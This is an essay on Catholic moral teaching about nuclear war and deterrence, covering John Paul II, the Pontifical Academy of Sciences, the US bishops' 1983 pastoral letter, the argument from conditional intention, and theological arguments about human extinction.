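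In his speech to the scientists, John Paul also warned against three temptations: to develop technology for its own sake, "as if one should always do what is technically possible"; to develop it only for profit; and to develop it to gain or keep power. All three concern why people build a technology, whereas the moral tests of the 1950s and 1960s mostly concerned what a weapon does when someone fires it. He also cited an estimate that about half the world's researchers worked for military purposes, and complained that one soldier's equipment cost many times more than a child's education. The Council had already argued that military spending injures the poor, and John Paul added that military work also takes up scientists' working lives.

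### The Academy's medical statement and the delegations

John Paul relied on the Pontifical Academy of Sciences for the facts about nuclear war. Physics Today reported in April 1982 that the academy had 70 members, only a few of them Catholic. At John Paul's request, its president, the Brazilian medical biologist Carlos Chagas, brought together about a dozen scientists in the spring of 1980 to study the consequences of a nuclear war and suggest what the Pope might say and do.

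Fourteen specialists met under Chagas on 7 and 8 October 1981. They included the physicists Victor Weisskopf and Edoardo Amaldi, and Howard Hiatt, dean of the Harvard School of Public Health. John Paul attached their statement to his December letter to the president of the UN General Assembly, published as *Letter of His Holiness John Paul II to H.E. Ismat T. Kittani* (1981).

The scientists mainly argued that medicine could do almost nothing after a nuclear attack. They used an official estimate that a one-megaton bomb exploding over the centre of a city of two million people would kill 250,000 and severely injure 500,000. If the city had 18,000 hospital beds, no more than 5,000 would remain relatively undamaged, enough for one per cent of the injured. They also described a 20-year-old man whom a Boston hospital had treated for burns after a car accident. He received 140 litres of plasma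 and 147 litres of red blood cells and had six operations, but died on his 33rd day in hospital. Four hundred such patients at once would have overwhelmed every hospital in Boston.

The scientists thought that limiting an attack to military targets would not help much, because military sites are scattered across a country and the wind would spread the radiation. They concluded that prevention was the only recourse, as it is for a disease that doctors cannot treat. They wrote this to counter recent talk of winning or surviving a nuclear war. They admitted that they had no expertise in security, but thought scientists had a duty to tell leaders if their plans were based on mistaken medical assumptions.

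The scientists did not claim that a nuclear war would kill everyone. They wrote of what "could be" civilisation's last epidemic, and of genetic damage to future generations, "should there be any". They thought other biological and geophysical effects were likely, but that nobody knew enough to predict them with confidence.

John Paul was less careful than the scientists in his covering letter. They expected radiation to cause irreversible brain damage in many of those exposed in the womb, whereas he wrote of such damage "in huge sectors of the population". They thought that knowledge of the medical facts might help interrupt the arms race and so help prevent a war, whereas he wrote that "only" an end to the arms race could prevent it. These differences don't weaken the scientists' finding about hospitals, but their statement is a better source than the letter for what they believed. Catholics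 are not obliged to accept a medical detail merely because a pope repeated it.

The Pope also asked the leaders of the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union to receive delegations from the Academy, which would present the statement. Weisskopf told Physics Today that President Reagan gave his group about 15 minutes and did not ask them to sit down. The biologist David Baltimore complained that American policy did not seem to reflect how different nuclear weapons were from conventional ones. Reagan agreed that preventing nuclear war was extremely important, but said the United States had to negotiate from a position of strength, which it then lacked. Margaret Thatcher, François Mitterrand and Leonid Brezhnev gave their visitors more time, and the French and Soviet receptions were warmer. Brezhnev offered to work further with the Vatican on the issue. Nothing in Weisskopf's account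 suggests that the visits changed any government's policy.

In August 1982 John Paul wrote to scientists meeting at Erice, in Sicily, to explain why he had made such efforts. He said that thinking about a nuclear war meant considering "the very survival of mankind" and the fate of everything civilisation had handed down, and that this was closely linked with his pastoral mission (Holy See, 1982).

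### The declaration of 1982

The following month the Academy assembled a much larger group. The presidents of 36 national academies of science, or their representatives, took part, according to Crisis Magazine's *Statement by Religious Leaders*. John Paul later put the number of scientists at 58 in EWTN's *To Representatives of the World of Science and Art* (1983). Hiatt told one Academy member, in a letter asking for his signature, that the scientists had been virtually unanimous, according to a National Library of Medicine catalogue entry. The appeal extended beyond the West, since the Soviet Academy of Sciences was among those that later sent people to explain the text.

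The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Declaration on Prevention of Nuclear War* (1982) put the world's arsenals at some 50,000 nuclear weapons, with the explosive power of a million Hiroshima bombs, or about three tons of TNT for every person on earth. The scientists held that no defence could protect cities, since even a single warhead that got through would cause massive destruction. They thought that the size of the stockpiles and their wide dispersal among the armed forces made use by accident or miscalculation more likely in a crisis, and that any use, however limited, would very probably grow into general nuclear war.

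On survival, they were again more cautious than the Pope had been in Hiroshima. They wrote that a major war could "wipe out a large part of civilization", endanger what remained, and cause irreversible ecological and genetic changes "whose limits cannot be predicted". The last phrase is close to Pius XII's control test, though being unable to predict a limit is not quite the same as knowing there is none.

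The 1981 group had avoided security policy, but this one demanded that states never use nuclear weapons first, stop fighting at once if anyone did use them, and negotiate cuts that each side could verify. The scientists ultimately wanted complete nuclear disarmament. Until then, according to the typescript of 24 September, the sole purpose of the weapons "must be to deter nuclear war". This was consistent with John Paul's message to the UN that June, in which he had called deterrence morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament.

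They also appealed to religious leaders to proclaim what was at stake. In Vienna in January 1983, six scientists, among them Hiatt, Weisskopf and two members of the Soviet Academy, explained the declaration to a group of religious leaders, who then issued a statement of their own. The Pontifical Academy drew on the declaration again in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and National Catholic Reporter's *Pontifical Academy of Sciences raises alarm about nuclear weapons* quotes members repeating parts of it.

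In 1985 the Academy began a report on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield. The Reagan administration lobbied the Vatican to suppress the report, while the Soviet foreign minister urged the Pope to criticise the plan publicly. According to *The Vatican's Nuclear Diplomacy from the Cold War to the Present* (Bateman, 2019), John Paul made sure the report never came out because he did not want to seem to support a Soviet cause. The Academy gave him information that governments had to take seriously, but he decided when to use it, partly for diplomatic reasons.

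### Nuclear winter

The scientists of 1981 had declined to predict what a nuclear war would do to the planet as a whole, but others soon tried. Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* (1984) describes how, in 1982, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that smoke from the fires might do as much harm as the blast and fallout. Soot from burning cities and forests would block sunlight, leaving the land below cold and dark, and crops would fail even in countries that had not been attacked. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the theory famous. In a film clip reproduced by Retro Report, he warned that most survivors would starve and that the extinction of the human species "would be a real possibility", much the same words that John Paul had used in Hiroshima.

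The Academy held its own meeting on nuclear winter in January 1984 and published the result as a warning. If the theory was right, smoke from a large enough attack would drift over neutral countries and the attacker's own, and nobody could stop it. That would undermine a general's claim to have respected the principle of discrimination and kept his weapons under control, even if he had aimed only at missile silos in empty country. Such smoke would come closer to the total loss of control Pius had spoken of than anything the doctors had described.

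The estimates have changed several times since. In *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, Turco (1986) listed several large studies made since late 1984, including one by the US National Research Council. In the later 1980s, climate models that took better account of the heat stored in the oceans gave a milder and shorter cooling, which some researchers called a nuclear autumn. Newer models, from about 2007, again produced severe cooling that lasted for years, with widespread famine even after a regional war. Researchers still disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and few expect a nuclear war to kill everyone. It is therefore safer to say that a full-scale nuclear war could cause a collapse from which civilisation might not recover than to say that it would exterminate humanity.

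### What is wrong with ending humanity

The most obvious reason nuclear annihilation would be wrong is that it would kill everyone. Catholic teaching already forbade this, because it forbade destroying whole cities. But if the killing were the only wrong, the end of humanity would differ from other massacres only in scale. If all couples freely decided to have no children, and the last people died peacefully in old age, nobody would have been killed, yet many people, Catholic or not, would still think that something terrible had happened.

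A second answer is that destroying humanity would show contempt for God and his gift of creation, since Christians believe that God made the world, called it good and made human beings in his own image. The Council had called the destruction of cities a crime against God as well as man. John Paul II (1985), in *Radiomessage of Pope John Paul II to the People of Japan*, described the Church's work against war and death as a duty before "the Lord of Life". In a speech to the Academy, *Science in the Service of Peace* (1983), he had cited Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, for the view that truth is the goal of the whole universe, and added that the universe "yearns for its truth to be discovered by the human intellect". He was praising science and did not mention extinction, but if he was right, human extinction would deprive the universe of the creatures on earth who could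 understand it.

There are two kinds of duty to future generations. The first is owed to people who will exist. A war that damages their genes or poisons their soil wrongs them, which is partly what the Academy's scientists had in mind. The second is a duty to ensure that there are future people at all. It is harder to explain, because if we fail, there will be nobody to complain. John Paul spoke often of the future of humanity without separating the two. *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, a theologian's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Christian imagination could help people feel a moral connection with their descendants and make sacrifices for them. That might motivate people, but it leaves open whether anyone has a duty to ensure those descendants are born.

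### Riedener's argument and the longtermist one

In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (2021), the philosopher Stefan Riedener tries to work out what Aquinas's principles imply about extinction. The paper has no Church authority, and Riedener often disagrees with Aquinas on specific issues such as the death penalty and the treatment of animals. It is useful because it states reasons that the papal texts leave implicit. Riedener considers only cases in which humanity causes its own extinction and no other intelligence takes its place, and he gives three arguments that such an extinction would be worse than the deaths alone.

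The first comes from natural law. Aquinas thought that God's plan for human beings shows in their natural inclinations, one of which is to have and raise children. No individual has to do so, and Aquinas approved of celibacy, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If humanity destroyed itself, it would fail in that duty permanently, and every other human purpose would fail too, since they all depend on there being people. This explains what is wrong in the case of the childless couples. Riedener admits that not all Christians have thought this way. St Paul, for example, seems to have wished that everyone could be celibate.

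The next argument concerns humility. Aquinas considered pride the gravest sin, and it includes grasping at powers that belong to God, such as decisions over life and death. Riedener notes that in most scenarios of self-extinction, people fall victim to a technology, such as nuclear weapons or AI, because they overestimated their control over it. This argument bears on risk more directly than the other two, because a government that gambles with everyone's survival is equally proud whether or not disaster follows.

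His third argument concerns the value of humanity. Aquinas held that human beings alone among bodily creatures can know God, and that this makes them his image. For Aquinas, a world of flourishing societies therefore differs in kind from one containing a single contented lizard, whereas a utilitarian, who judges actions by the welfare they produce, would see only a difference of degree. On Aquinas's view, the loss of humanity would change creation itself.

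Longtermists reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They think the far future matters enormously, largely because so many people could live in it. In Riedener's example, humanity survives for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living for a hundred years. That amounts to 100 million billion future lives. Raising the probability of that future by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much, in expected welfare, as saving a billion lives for certain.

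The Thomist arguments don't depend on these numbers, and would apply with nearly the same force if humanity had only ten thousand years left. They also create a different sort of duty. A longtermist treats reducing the risk of extinction as a way of doing good, to be compared with feeding the hungry, and may conclude that nearly all the money should go to it. Riedener treats it mainly as a duty not to do wrong, like the duty not to kill, which nobody can fulfil by giving generously to charity. A Thomist also may not kill an innocent scientist to lower the risk, though a strict utilitarian would have to if it lowered the risk enough.

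Riedener's argument is weaker for small risks. Extinction would nearly always be an unintended effect, so the principle of double effect applies, along with Aquinas's requirement of "due care". Riedener compares humanity to a driver who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting. But Aquinas also wrote that consequences do not make an act worse if they follow from it only by accident and seldom. Riedener replies that this cannot be right, since it is wrong to throw stones off a cliff even if they would hit someone only one time in twenty. He thinks a modern Thomist would use expected value or something like it. That seems reasonable, but it brings back the kind of calculation longtermists use, at least for deciding how much risk a technology's benefits can justify. A ban on any increase in extinction risk, however tiny, would permit hardly any research.

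He also leaves open how to judge the replacement of humanity by a non-human intelligence of its own making. This might be a failure to preserve the species or a fulfilment of human ingenuity, and the universe might lose its most valuable creatures or gain better ones. The natural law argument seems to count against it, since the species would still end. The argument from the value of humanity is less helpful because it rests on the capacity to know God, and it would first have to be shown whether a machine could have that capacity.

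### The objection from providence

A believer might think this worry unnecessary. If God knows everything, can do anything and loves what he has made, he will not let humanity destroy itself, or will allow it only for some greater good. Some Christians would add that God became man to redeem humanity and is unlikely to let it perish two thousand years later. They can also cite God's promise to Noah after the flood never to destroy all life that way again.

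Riedener answers by comparing extinction to road accidents. Christians believe that providence extends to the roads, yet they still check their brakes and stop at red lights. Trust in God may console them when something goes wrong, but it does not excuse them from taking care beforehand. A believer could reply that extinction is a special case, since God may allow any number of crashes without giving up his purpose for humanity. But God has allowed a great deal of suffering, so it is hard to be confident that he would rule out extinction. His promise to Noah mentions only a flood, and in the Book of Revelation the nations gather for battle shortly before earth and heaven pass away.

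Even a firm guarantee of survival would not make precautions pointless. Aquinas taught that providence works through created causes, including human choices. If God intends humanity to survive, he may intend this to happen because diplomats negotiate a treaty or an officer doubts a false alarm. According to Riedener, the theologian Dominic Roser has suggested that Christians may give up some control. Riedener finds this position unstable, because God's existence seems to warrant either full caution or none, and few Christians would check their brakes half as often as an atheist would.

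The expectation that history will end with Christ's return does not make it acceptable to cause human extinction, just as the fact that everyone eventually dies does not make murder acceptable.

John Paul was arguing against fatalism when he told his audience at the Peace Memorial that humanity "is not destined to self-destruction", though the words could sound like a promise that God would prevent it. In the same passage he spoke of people's freedom to choose what is right. He told the scientists more bluntly that "your future is in your own hands."

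## 1982 to 1988: accepting deterrence on conditions

On 11 June 1982, Cardinal Agostino Casaroli, the Vatican's secretary of state, read a message from John Paul II to the UN General Assembly's second special session on disarmament. He read it in French to a nearly empty press gallery, according to Crisis Magazine's *The Pope, the Press, and Nuclear Deterrence*. The Council had let deterrence continue without judging it, but in one sentence of this message John Paul judged it acceptable. He added so many qualifications that both defenders and opponents of the weapons could quote him, and Catholics argued about the sentence for the rest of the decade.

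### The qualifications in the Pope's message

John Paul II (1982) wrote in paragraph 8 of *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly* that deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable", though nearly every other phrase in the sentence limits that approval.

The phrase "in current conditions" limits the judgement to the world of 1982. John Paul had described that world earlier in the message: two armed camps, each afraid that the other had plans no statesman would admit to. There was also no supranational authority of the kind John XXIII had wanted. If those conditions changed, the judgement would have to be made again.

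The condition that deterrence be "based on balance" excludes trying to get ahead. But in paragraph 3 John Paul quoted Paul VI's remark that each side in a balance of power tries to secure "a certain margin of superiority", for fear of falling behind. He thought this tendency still prevailed, perhaps more strongly than before. So by his own account, deterrence was already moving away from the condition on which he accepted it.

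John Paul II accepted deterrence "certainly not as an end in itself" but as a step towards progressive disarmament. A government that means to keep its weapons indefinitely, however safely it guards them, cannot claim this approval. He did not say how fast governments had to disarm. He wanted reductions to be negotiated, balanced, simultaneous and internationally controlled, and to also cover conventional arms, which took 80 per cent of military spending.

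"May still be judged" is weaker than "is", and "still" suggests that the permission could run out. The UN's English translation includes "still", but the French sentence printed in Crisis Magazine has no word for it. That may be a copying error, so it is unwise to rely much on the word.

In the next sentence John Paul called this kind of peace a "minimum", always open to "the real danger of explosion", and said people must not be satisfied with it. He was therefore tolerating an arrangement he thought could end in disaster. Near the end of the message he described the production and possession of arms as "a consequence of an ethical crisis", and in August he told the scientists at Erice that deterrence could not be a final goal or a secure means of keeping the peace. *Introduction to Texts of the Catholic Church* places the high point of Catholic approval of deterrence in the June message,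 though even there the approval was limited.

John Paul did not address what a government may threaten in order to deter, or what it may intend to do if deterrence fails.

### Three drafts and a vote

The American bishops were already working on their own answer. A committee under Joseph Bernardin, then Archbishop of Cincinnati, met fourteen times between July 1981 and July 1982. Its members included Thomas Gumbleton, a leader of the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi USA, and John O'Connor, a bishop who had spent much of his life as a navy chaplain. The committee heard from two former defence secretaries, Harold Brown and James Schlesinger, as well as Paul Ramsey and Gene Sharp, an expert on non-violent resistance. It also met Caspar Weinberger, the serving defence secretary.

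The first draft appeared in June 1982, the month of the Pope's message, and the bishops debated a second draft in public that November. Time reported that they mainly criticized the doctrine of deterrence. They conceded that the American threat to retaliate might prevent a war, but found the policy unsatisfactory because it maintained a balance of terror, and they objected that it took money from programmes for the poor.

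On 18 and 19 January 1983 the Americans met representatives of European bishops' conferences and the Holy See at the Vatican. Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, chaired the meeting. In its summary, the Vatican asked the Americans to make clearer when they were teaching moral principles and when they were applying them. In their final letter they called the consultation "very helpful". They sorted their statements by authority in the letter's opening paragraphs, and gave their treatment of first use as an example of a judgement on which people of good will could differ.

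The bishops debated the third draft in Chicago from 1 to 3 May (Fahey 2022, *Bishop Thomas Gumbleton and Pax Christi USA's Contribution*) and adopted it by 238 votes to 9. They also approved an official summary, which the United States Catholic Conference (1983) warned was not part of the letter. People who quote the summary often overlook this.

### Cities, first use and limited war

The bishops started with a rule they considered absolute: nobody may use nuclear weapons to destroy cities or other mainly civilian targets, even in retaliation for the destruction of their own cities. In the USCCB text, they added that no Christian can rightfully carry out orders to deliberately kill non-combatants. Under this teaching, a Catholic missile officer must refuse such an order even after Soviet warheads have destroyed Chicago.

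The American bishops considered a case that *Gaudium et Spes* had not dealt with, in which a commander aims at a military target and kills a city's population as a side effect. Government officials had assured them that the United States did not target Soviet civilians "as such". The bishops accepted this, at least in principle, as an answer to the charge of indiscriminate attack. But advisers had told them that the American war plan listed 60 "military" targets in Moscow alone, and some 40,000 in the whole Soviet Union. Officials agreed that civilian deaths would quickly become catastrophic once the two sides had used any substantial number of weapons.

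The bishops therefore judged such strikes by proportionality as well, concluding that they could be wrong because of the number of deaths, whatever the planners intended. They wrote that only "a perverted political policy or moral casuistry" could justify "indirectly" killing a million people who happened to live near a target. This argument closes most of the gap in the Council's declaration, though the bishops admitted that people can disagree about proportion in less extreme cases.

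The bishops also could not see "any situation" that would justify starting a nuclear war, on however small a scale. This conflicted with NATO's plan to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. The bishops thought even a small nuclear strike on a tank column would very probably lead to larger ones, because commanders in battle would lose control of the number of weapons and the choice of targets. They did not claim that such a strike was wrong in itself.

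The bishops called the first use of nuclear weapons unjustifiable, but they recognised that NATO would need time to renounce it. They urged the alliance to move rapidly towards a no-first-use pledge while it built up other defences, in effect accepting that it would go on threatening something wrong in the meantime.

That left retaliation in a limited nuclear war. The bishops admitted that experts had not settled whether such a war could stay limited, and did not try to settle it. They asked whether leaders would know what was happening, whether they could make very precise decisions under stress and with scraps of information, and whether commanders could keep to their targets amid the destruction. They also asked how anyone could rule out computer errors, whether millions would still die, and how limited the radiation and famine would be. Until these questions had satisfactory answers,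 the burden of proof lay with those who claimed that real limits were possible.

This followed from an older rule that a government going to war must show it has a reasonable hope of success. The bishops applied the rule to a case where there was "no experience of control, much testimony against its possibility", and where a mistake could endanger the whole human community. They concluded that nobody was justified in exposing humanity to the risk. The lack of evidence counted against the people who wanted to fight a limited war, so the bishops did not have to prove that one would escalate.

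A strategist could reasonably object that he can never meet this burden, because the only conclusive evidence would be a nuclear war that stayed limited, and the bishops' rule is meant to prevent anyone from fighting one. But some of the bishops' questions, such as how well command systems would survive an attack, can be studied without a war. The lack of a safe test is also a poor reason to ask for less evidence when a failed test could kill millions.

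### Three conditions for deterrence

"May a nation threaten what it may never do?" the bishops asked in paragraph 137. "May it possess what it may never use?" They gave no direct answer to either question. They saw two dangers, nuclear war and the loss of freedom by nations that could not defend themselves, and thought that a balance of forces could be seen as protection against both. Relying on the Pope's message, they arrived at "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance" and set three conditions:

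1. Deterrence may exist only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons. A government may not plan for long series of strikes and counterstrikes, or for "prevailing" in a nuclear war.
2. A government may keep enough weapons to deter. It may not seek superiority.
3. Deterrence must be a step towards progressive disarmament. Governments have to assess each new weapon or change of doctrine by whether it makes disarmament more or less likely.

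The bishops used these conditions to judge actual weapons. They opposed missiles that were easy to hit but could destroy enemy missiles in their silos, since a state would be tempted to fire them first. They supported a verifiable halt to new nuclear weapons on both sides, deep cuts in arsenals and a complete ban on tests. They also asked for stronger control over the weapons, but warned that advanced command systems must not become "mere hair triggers for automatic launch on warning".

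The bishops wanted each side to take some limited steps on its own for a fixed period, and to reverse them if the other did not respond. They did not recommend unilateral disarmament. Their example was President Kennedy's announcement in 1963 that the United States would stop nuclear tests. Khrushchev proposed a limited test ban the following month, and a treaty followed.

It is fairly easy to tell whether a government is planning to win a nuclear war, but much harder to say when disarmament has become too slow to count as disarmament, and the bishops set no rate or deadline. The letter mentions "strong voices" among the bishops who pointed out that deterrence had not led to much disarmament and feared that governments would use even a conditional acceptance to justify building more weapons.

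| Judgement | Paragraphs | Weight | What could change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never attack civilians, even in retaliation | 147–149 | Binding principle | Nothing |
| Never start a nuclear war | 150–156 | Prudential judgement | Good evidence that commanders could prevent escalation |
| Doubt that a nuclear war could stay limited | 157–161 | Prudential judgement, with the burden of proof on the other side | Satisfactory answers to the bishops' questions |
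| Tolerate deterrence for a time | 186–188 | Prudential application of the Pope's judgement | Failure to meet the three conditions |

The bishops treated uncertainty differently when judging deterrence and limited war. Some Catholics had urged them to condemn deterrence because an accident or a deliberate launch could escalate beyond any moral purpose. The bishops declined, partly because this would require "highly technical judgments about hypothetical events", so they counted doubt against the critics. Their case against limited war also rested on hypothetical events, but there they counted doubt against the strategists.

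The bishops had some reason to treat the two differently. Nobody was fighting a limited nuclear war, so forbidding one had no immediate downside, while giving up deterrence would have carried its own dangers. But a deterrent puts humanity at risk every day it exists. If that risk needs justifying, the bishops should have asked the defenders of deterrence for proof as well, or explained more fully why they did not.

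### The French and West German letters

Other bishops' conferences published letters in the same year and reached different conclusions on first use. The West German bishops approved *Gerechtigkeit schafft Frieden* (Justice Creates Peace) in April 1983. Like the Americans, they accepted deterrence only for a time, and on condition that the weapons did not make war more likely, were no more numerous than deterrence needed, and were compatible with disarmament. They did not ask NATO to renounce first use. A Soviet invasion would have begun in West Germany, and many people there thought it would be more likely without a nuclear threat. The American bishops, by contrast, wanted all sides to remove their short-range nuclear weapons, whose dangers they thought out of proportion to their deterrent value. They also wanted no nuclear weapons in places an invader might quickly overrun, where commanders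 would have to make rushed decisions about using them.

The French bishops were more favourable to deterrence in their statement of 8 November 1983. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they seem to have believed that the West had to threaten the Soviet Union with mass destruction to save its own civilisation, but that carrying out the threat would be a sin. France's small arsenal could do little except threaten cities. The French also thought that a no-first-use pledge would badly weaken NATO's ability to deter a Soviet attack (Bullert 1989, *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense*).

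All three conferences accepted the Council's ban on destroying cities, and all knew the Pope's 1982 statement on deterrence. They differed mainly on what Soviet leaders would do if the West changed its policy, a question on which bishops have no special authority. The French bishops also had to answer a moral question, because they permitted a threat to do something they said would always be wrong.

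### The argument from conditional intention

Three Catholic philosophers thought that no government could escape this problem. John Finnis taught law, Joseph Boyle philosophy and Germain Grisez Christian ethics. Grisez had argued since 1970 that deterrence involved an immoral intention to kill, and that everyone who shared the intention should repent and help dismantle the deterrent at once. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez (1987), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, developed the argument at length, and it goes roughly as follows:

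1. It is always wrong to intend to kill innocent people.
2. The nuclear powers threaten to destroy their enemies' cities, in exchange for cities of their own or as a final retaliation.
3. Anyone who makes such a threat sincerely already intends to carry it out if the enemy attacks.
4. An intention to do wrong is itself wrong, even if the occasion never comes.
5. Therefore deterrence of this kind is wrong now, while the missiles are still in their silos.

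Suppose a man decides to kill a witness if she testifies against him. He buys a gun and tells her his plan. She stays silent, so he never fires. He has still made himself a murderer in intention, and the success of his threat does not excuse him.

Grisez specified in 1982 that he objected to "the precise intent to kill" in the existing American threat, not to the weapons being deadly or nuclear, or to governments using them to deter. He cited the government's own doctrine, which called for retaliation focused on Soviet "values", a technical term for people and property as distinct from military forces. His argument would not condemn a deterrent that threatened only warships and remote bases. Strictly speaking, his argument does not contradict John Paul's message, since John Paul never said what a deterrent could threaten.

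The American bishops accepted the moral premises. They wrote that it was "not morally acceptable to intend to kill the innocent" as part of a strategy of deterrence. They could tolerate American policy only if it did not include that intention, and they relied largely on the government's assurance that it did not target civilians "as such". Finnis and his co-authors considered the phrase sophistry, because the policy still depended on the Soviet leaders' fear of losing their cities.

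One reply is that the leaders may be bluffing, since a president might have resolved privately never to retaliate. The review in The New York Review of Books reports the answer that a deterrent needs many people besides the president, and that the submarine crews, who must stand ready to fire, cannot be bluffing. A president who bluffs in this way avoids a murderous intention himself but requires others to form one. The public and the legislators who pay for the system would also have to support what they believed was a real threat.

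Another reply is that officials have not decided whether they would use the weapons, and do not need to. The mere existence of the weapons might be enough to deter Soviet leaders, who could never be sure whether the Americans would retaliate. An undecided person does not yet intend to kill anyone, but he has not ruled it out, and if an act is absolutely forbidden, a good person should not keep it as an option. It is also hard to keep a whole military organisation undecided. Bullert, who was attacking the bishops from the other side, asked whether an enemy would fear a state that had not trained its troops to fire and had no plan for using its weapons. A government could probably avoid wrongful intention or reliably frighten its enemy, but it would find it difficult to do both.

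In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka questioned whether it is always wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. He imagined a nation that knows its retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, some of them in countries that had taken no part in the war, and that the fallout and ash might even destroy the human race. Retaliating would plainly be wrong, yet forming the intention to retaliate may be the only way to prevent the attack. Kavka thought that forming this intention could be right, because the intention itself helps keep the peace. But he also saw that a decent and rational leader who knows he would have no good reason to retaliate cannot simply make himself intend to, and may have to corrupt himself first.

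Kavka's argument is powerful if intentions should be judged by their results. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought that people's intentions shape their character, so a nation that stands ready to commit a massacre has already been damaged by its readiness. Opponents of nuclear deterrence were themselves divided on this issue. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan opposed deterrence on other moral grounds but rejected the argument from conditional intention.

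The most common reply was that unilateral disarmament would be a catastrophe. The subtitle of Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No* called the book "the Catholic case for surrender." The book itself predicted that if the West gave up its deterrent, the Soviet Union would use its nuclear monopoly to extract concessions. At best Western countries would become like Finland, independent but careful not to offend Moscow, and at worst like Poland or Czechoslovakia. "We have not held that it is better to be Red than dead," the book said. It held only that these consequences could not make it right to intend the death of innocents.

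The reviewer thought they exaggerated the Soviet danger, because a country that could barely manage Poland was unlikely to want to govern France. They also had to take seriously his warning that a disarmed democracy might elect fanatics who would rebuild the arsenal, which might put innocent people in more danger than before. The political theorist Michael Walzer accepted that deliberately killing innocents is wrong, but argued that a state may have to do it in a supreme emergency, when its whole civilisation is at stake. His view is probably closest to what most supporters of deterrence believed. The Catholic bishops could not accept it, because they wrote in their summary that people must be willing not to intend or do evil "even to save our own lives or the lives of those we love".

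Johnson, in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, praised the book as so well written and so compelling in its own terms that "it hardly matters that it is wrong". He said it confuses an absolute commandment against killing the innocent with a principle that developed through history and for prudential reasons. The distinction may matter for hard cases, such as workers in an arms factory, but it matters much less for a threat against a whole city, where many of the victims would be children.

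The argument is hard to resist for anyone who accepts its first premise, as the bishops did. Their best defence was that a government could have a deterrent without threatening civilians, and that the American deterrent met this condition or could be made to. But they had said themselves that a deterrent aimed only at military forces might look like preparation for a first strike and make war more likely. They also doubted that any use of nuclear weapons could be moral, so there was very little a government could honestly threaten to do.

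### Did the letter change Catholic opinion?

Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, thought the letter had changed many minds. In an April 1985 article, "Why the Peace Pastoral Did Not Bomb", he compared answers to the General Social Survey, a regular American opinion survey, from before and after May 1983. Interviewers had asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on "the military, armaments and defense". Greeley found that opposition to weapons spending had risen 20 per cent among Catholics.

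The political scientist Kenneth Wald examined this claim in *Religious Elites and Public Opinion* (1992). He agreed that Catholics had reacted sharply against military spending after the letter, but found that the reaction did not last. In a 1985 Gallup poll, Catholics were 5 per cent more likely than Protestants to say that the United States spent too much on defence, about the same gap as before the letter.

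Greeley's figure for 1984 probably rests on fewer than 150 Catholics. The survey reached about 1,500 people that year, and roughly a quarter of Americans were Catholic. The researchers were also testing different wordings, so they put the original question to only about a third of respondents, and Greeley used only those answers. With so few people, sampling error alone could move the result by eight or nine percentage points in either direction. The survey also draws new respondents each year, so it did not follow the same Catholics over time.

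Researchers also disagreed about the question's wording. Henry Kenski and William Lockwood found a significant difference between Catholics and Protestants only on the original question, and concluded that the two groups did not really differ about defence spending. Wald preferred the original question because it was more precise. But it did not mention nuclear weapons, the main subject of the letter, and a Catholic could agree with the bishops about deterrence and still want to spend more on a larger conventional army.

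Even a real change might have had a cause other than the letter. In the autumn of 1983, new American missiles arrived in Europe and a widely watched television film depicted a nuclear attack on Kansas. Those events affected Protestants too, so a change found mainly among Catholics is some evidence that the letter had an effect. Wald's finding that Catholics with strong ties to the Church responded most is further evidence, since devout Catholics had historically been more nationalistic than others. But few Catholics seem to have encountered the letter at church. In a survey of the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10 per cent of parishioners had learned of it from the pulpit.

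U.S. Catholic's *Bombs away* (1988) quotes Jim Castelli, a journalist who wrote a book about the letter, as saying that only one Catholic in three had heard of it by 1987. He thought that figure misleading on its own. In Gallup polls from 1982 to 1984, between 70 and 84 per cent of Catholics supported a freeze on both sides' nuclear weapons, and a University of Notre Dame study put support at 92 per cent in 1983, when publicity was at its height. Castelli credited the letter with the difference. But he also said that bishops often take positions most American Catholics already hold. The polls suggest that this was largely true here, and that the letter most likely strengthened common opinions only briefly.

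The magazine surveyed its own readers, a more committed group than Catholics in general. Of those who responded, 82 per cent did not think it morally permissible to launch nuclear weapons, but only 20 per cent favoured unilateral disarmament. Most evidently shared the bishops' dilemma, wanting their country to keep, at least for a while, weapons they believed it would always be wrong to launch.

### The review of 1988

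The bishops had accepted deterrence only on conditions, so they had to check whether governments were meeting them. A committee under Bernardin, by then a cardinal, examined that question and Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield announced after the bishops had begun their letter. The full conference approved the committee's report on 25 June 1988.

Recent diplomacy gave the American bishops reason to be patient. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had signed a treaty in December 1987 to eliminate their medium-range land-based missiles. John Paul II (1988) had told the UN on 31 May, in *Message of His Holiness John Paul II to the Third Special Session*, that the two powers' determination gave grounds for hope. Many people had expected the bishops to repudiate deterrence, according to Bullert, but the bishops continued to tolerate it on the terms of 1983.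 Bullert's account is detailed but openly hostile, and he wrote it for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that supported the missile shield.

The bishops accepted that the shield had the good purpose of protecting civilians instead of threatening them, but said they also had to consider its means and consequences. They feared that it would obstruct arms control, provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles to overwhelm it, and tempt both sides to strike first while it was being deployed. They also thought the money should go to the poor. They would allow research within the limits of the existing treaty on missile defences, but judged that proposals to deploy the shield did "not measure up to the moral criteria". An earlier draft had called it "morally deficient", but the drafters softened this after John O'Connor, by then Cardinal Archbishop of New York, objected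 that it sounded like a sin.

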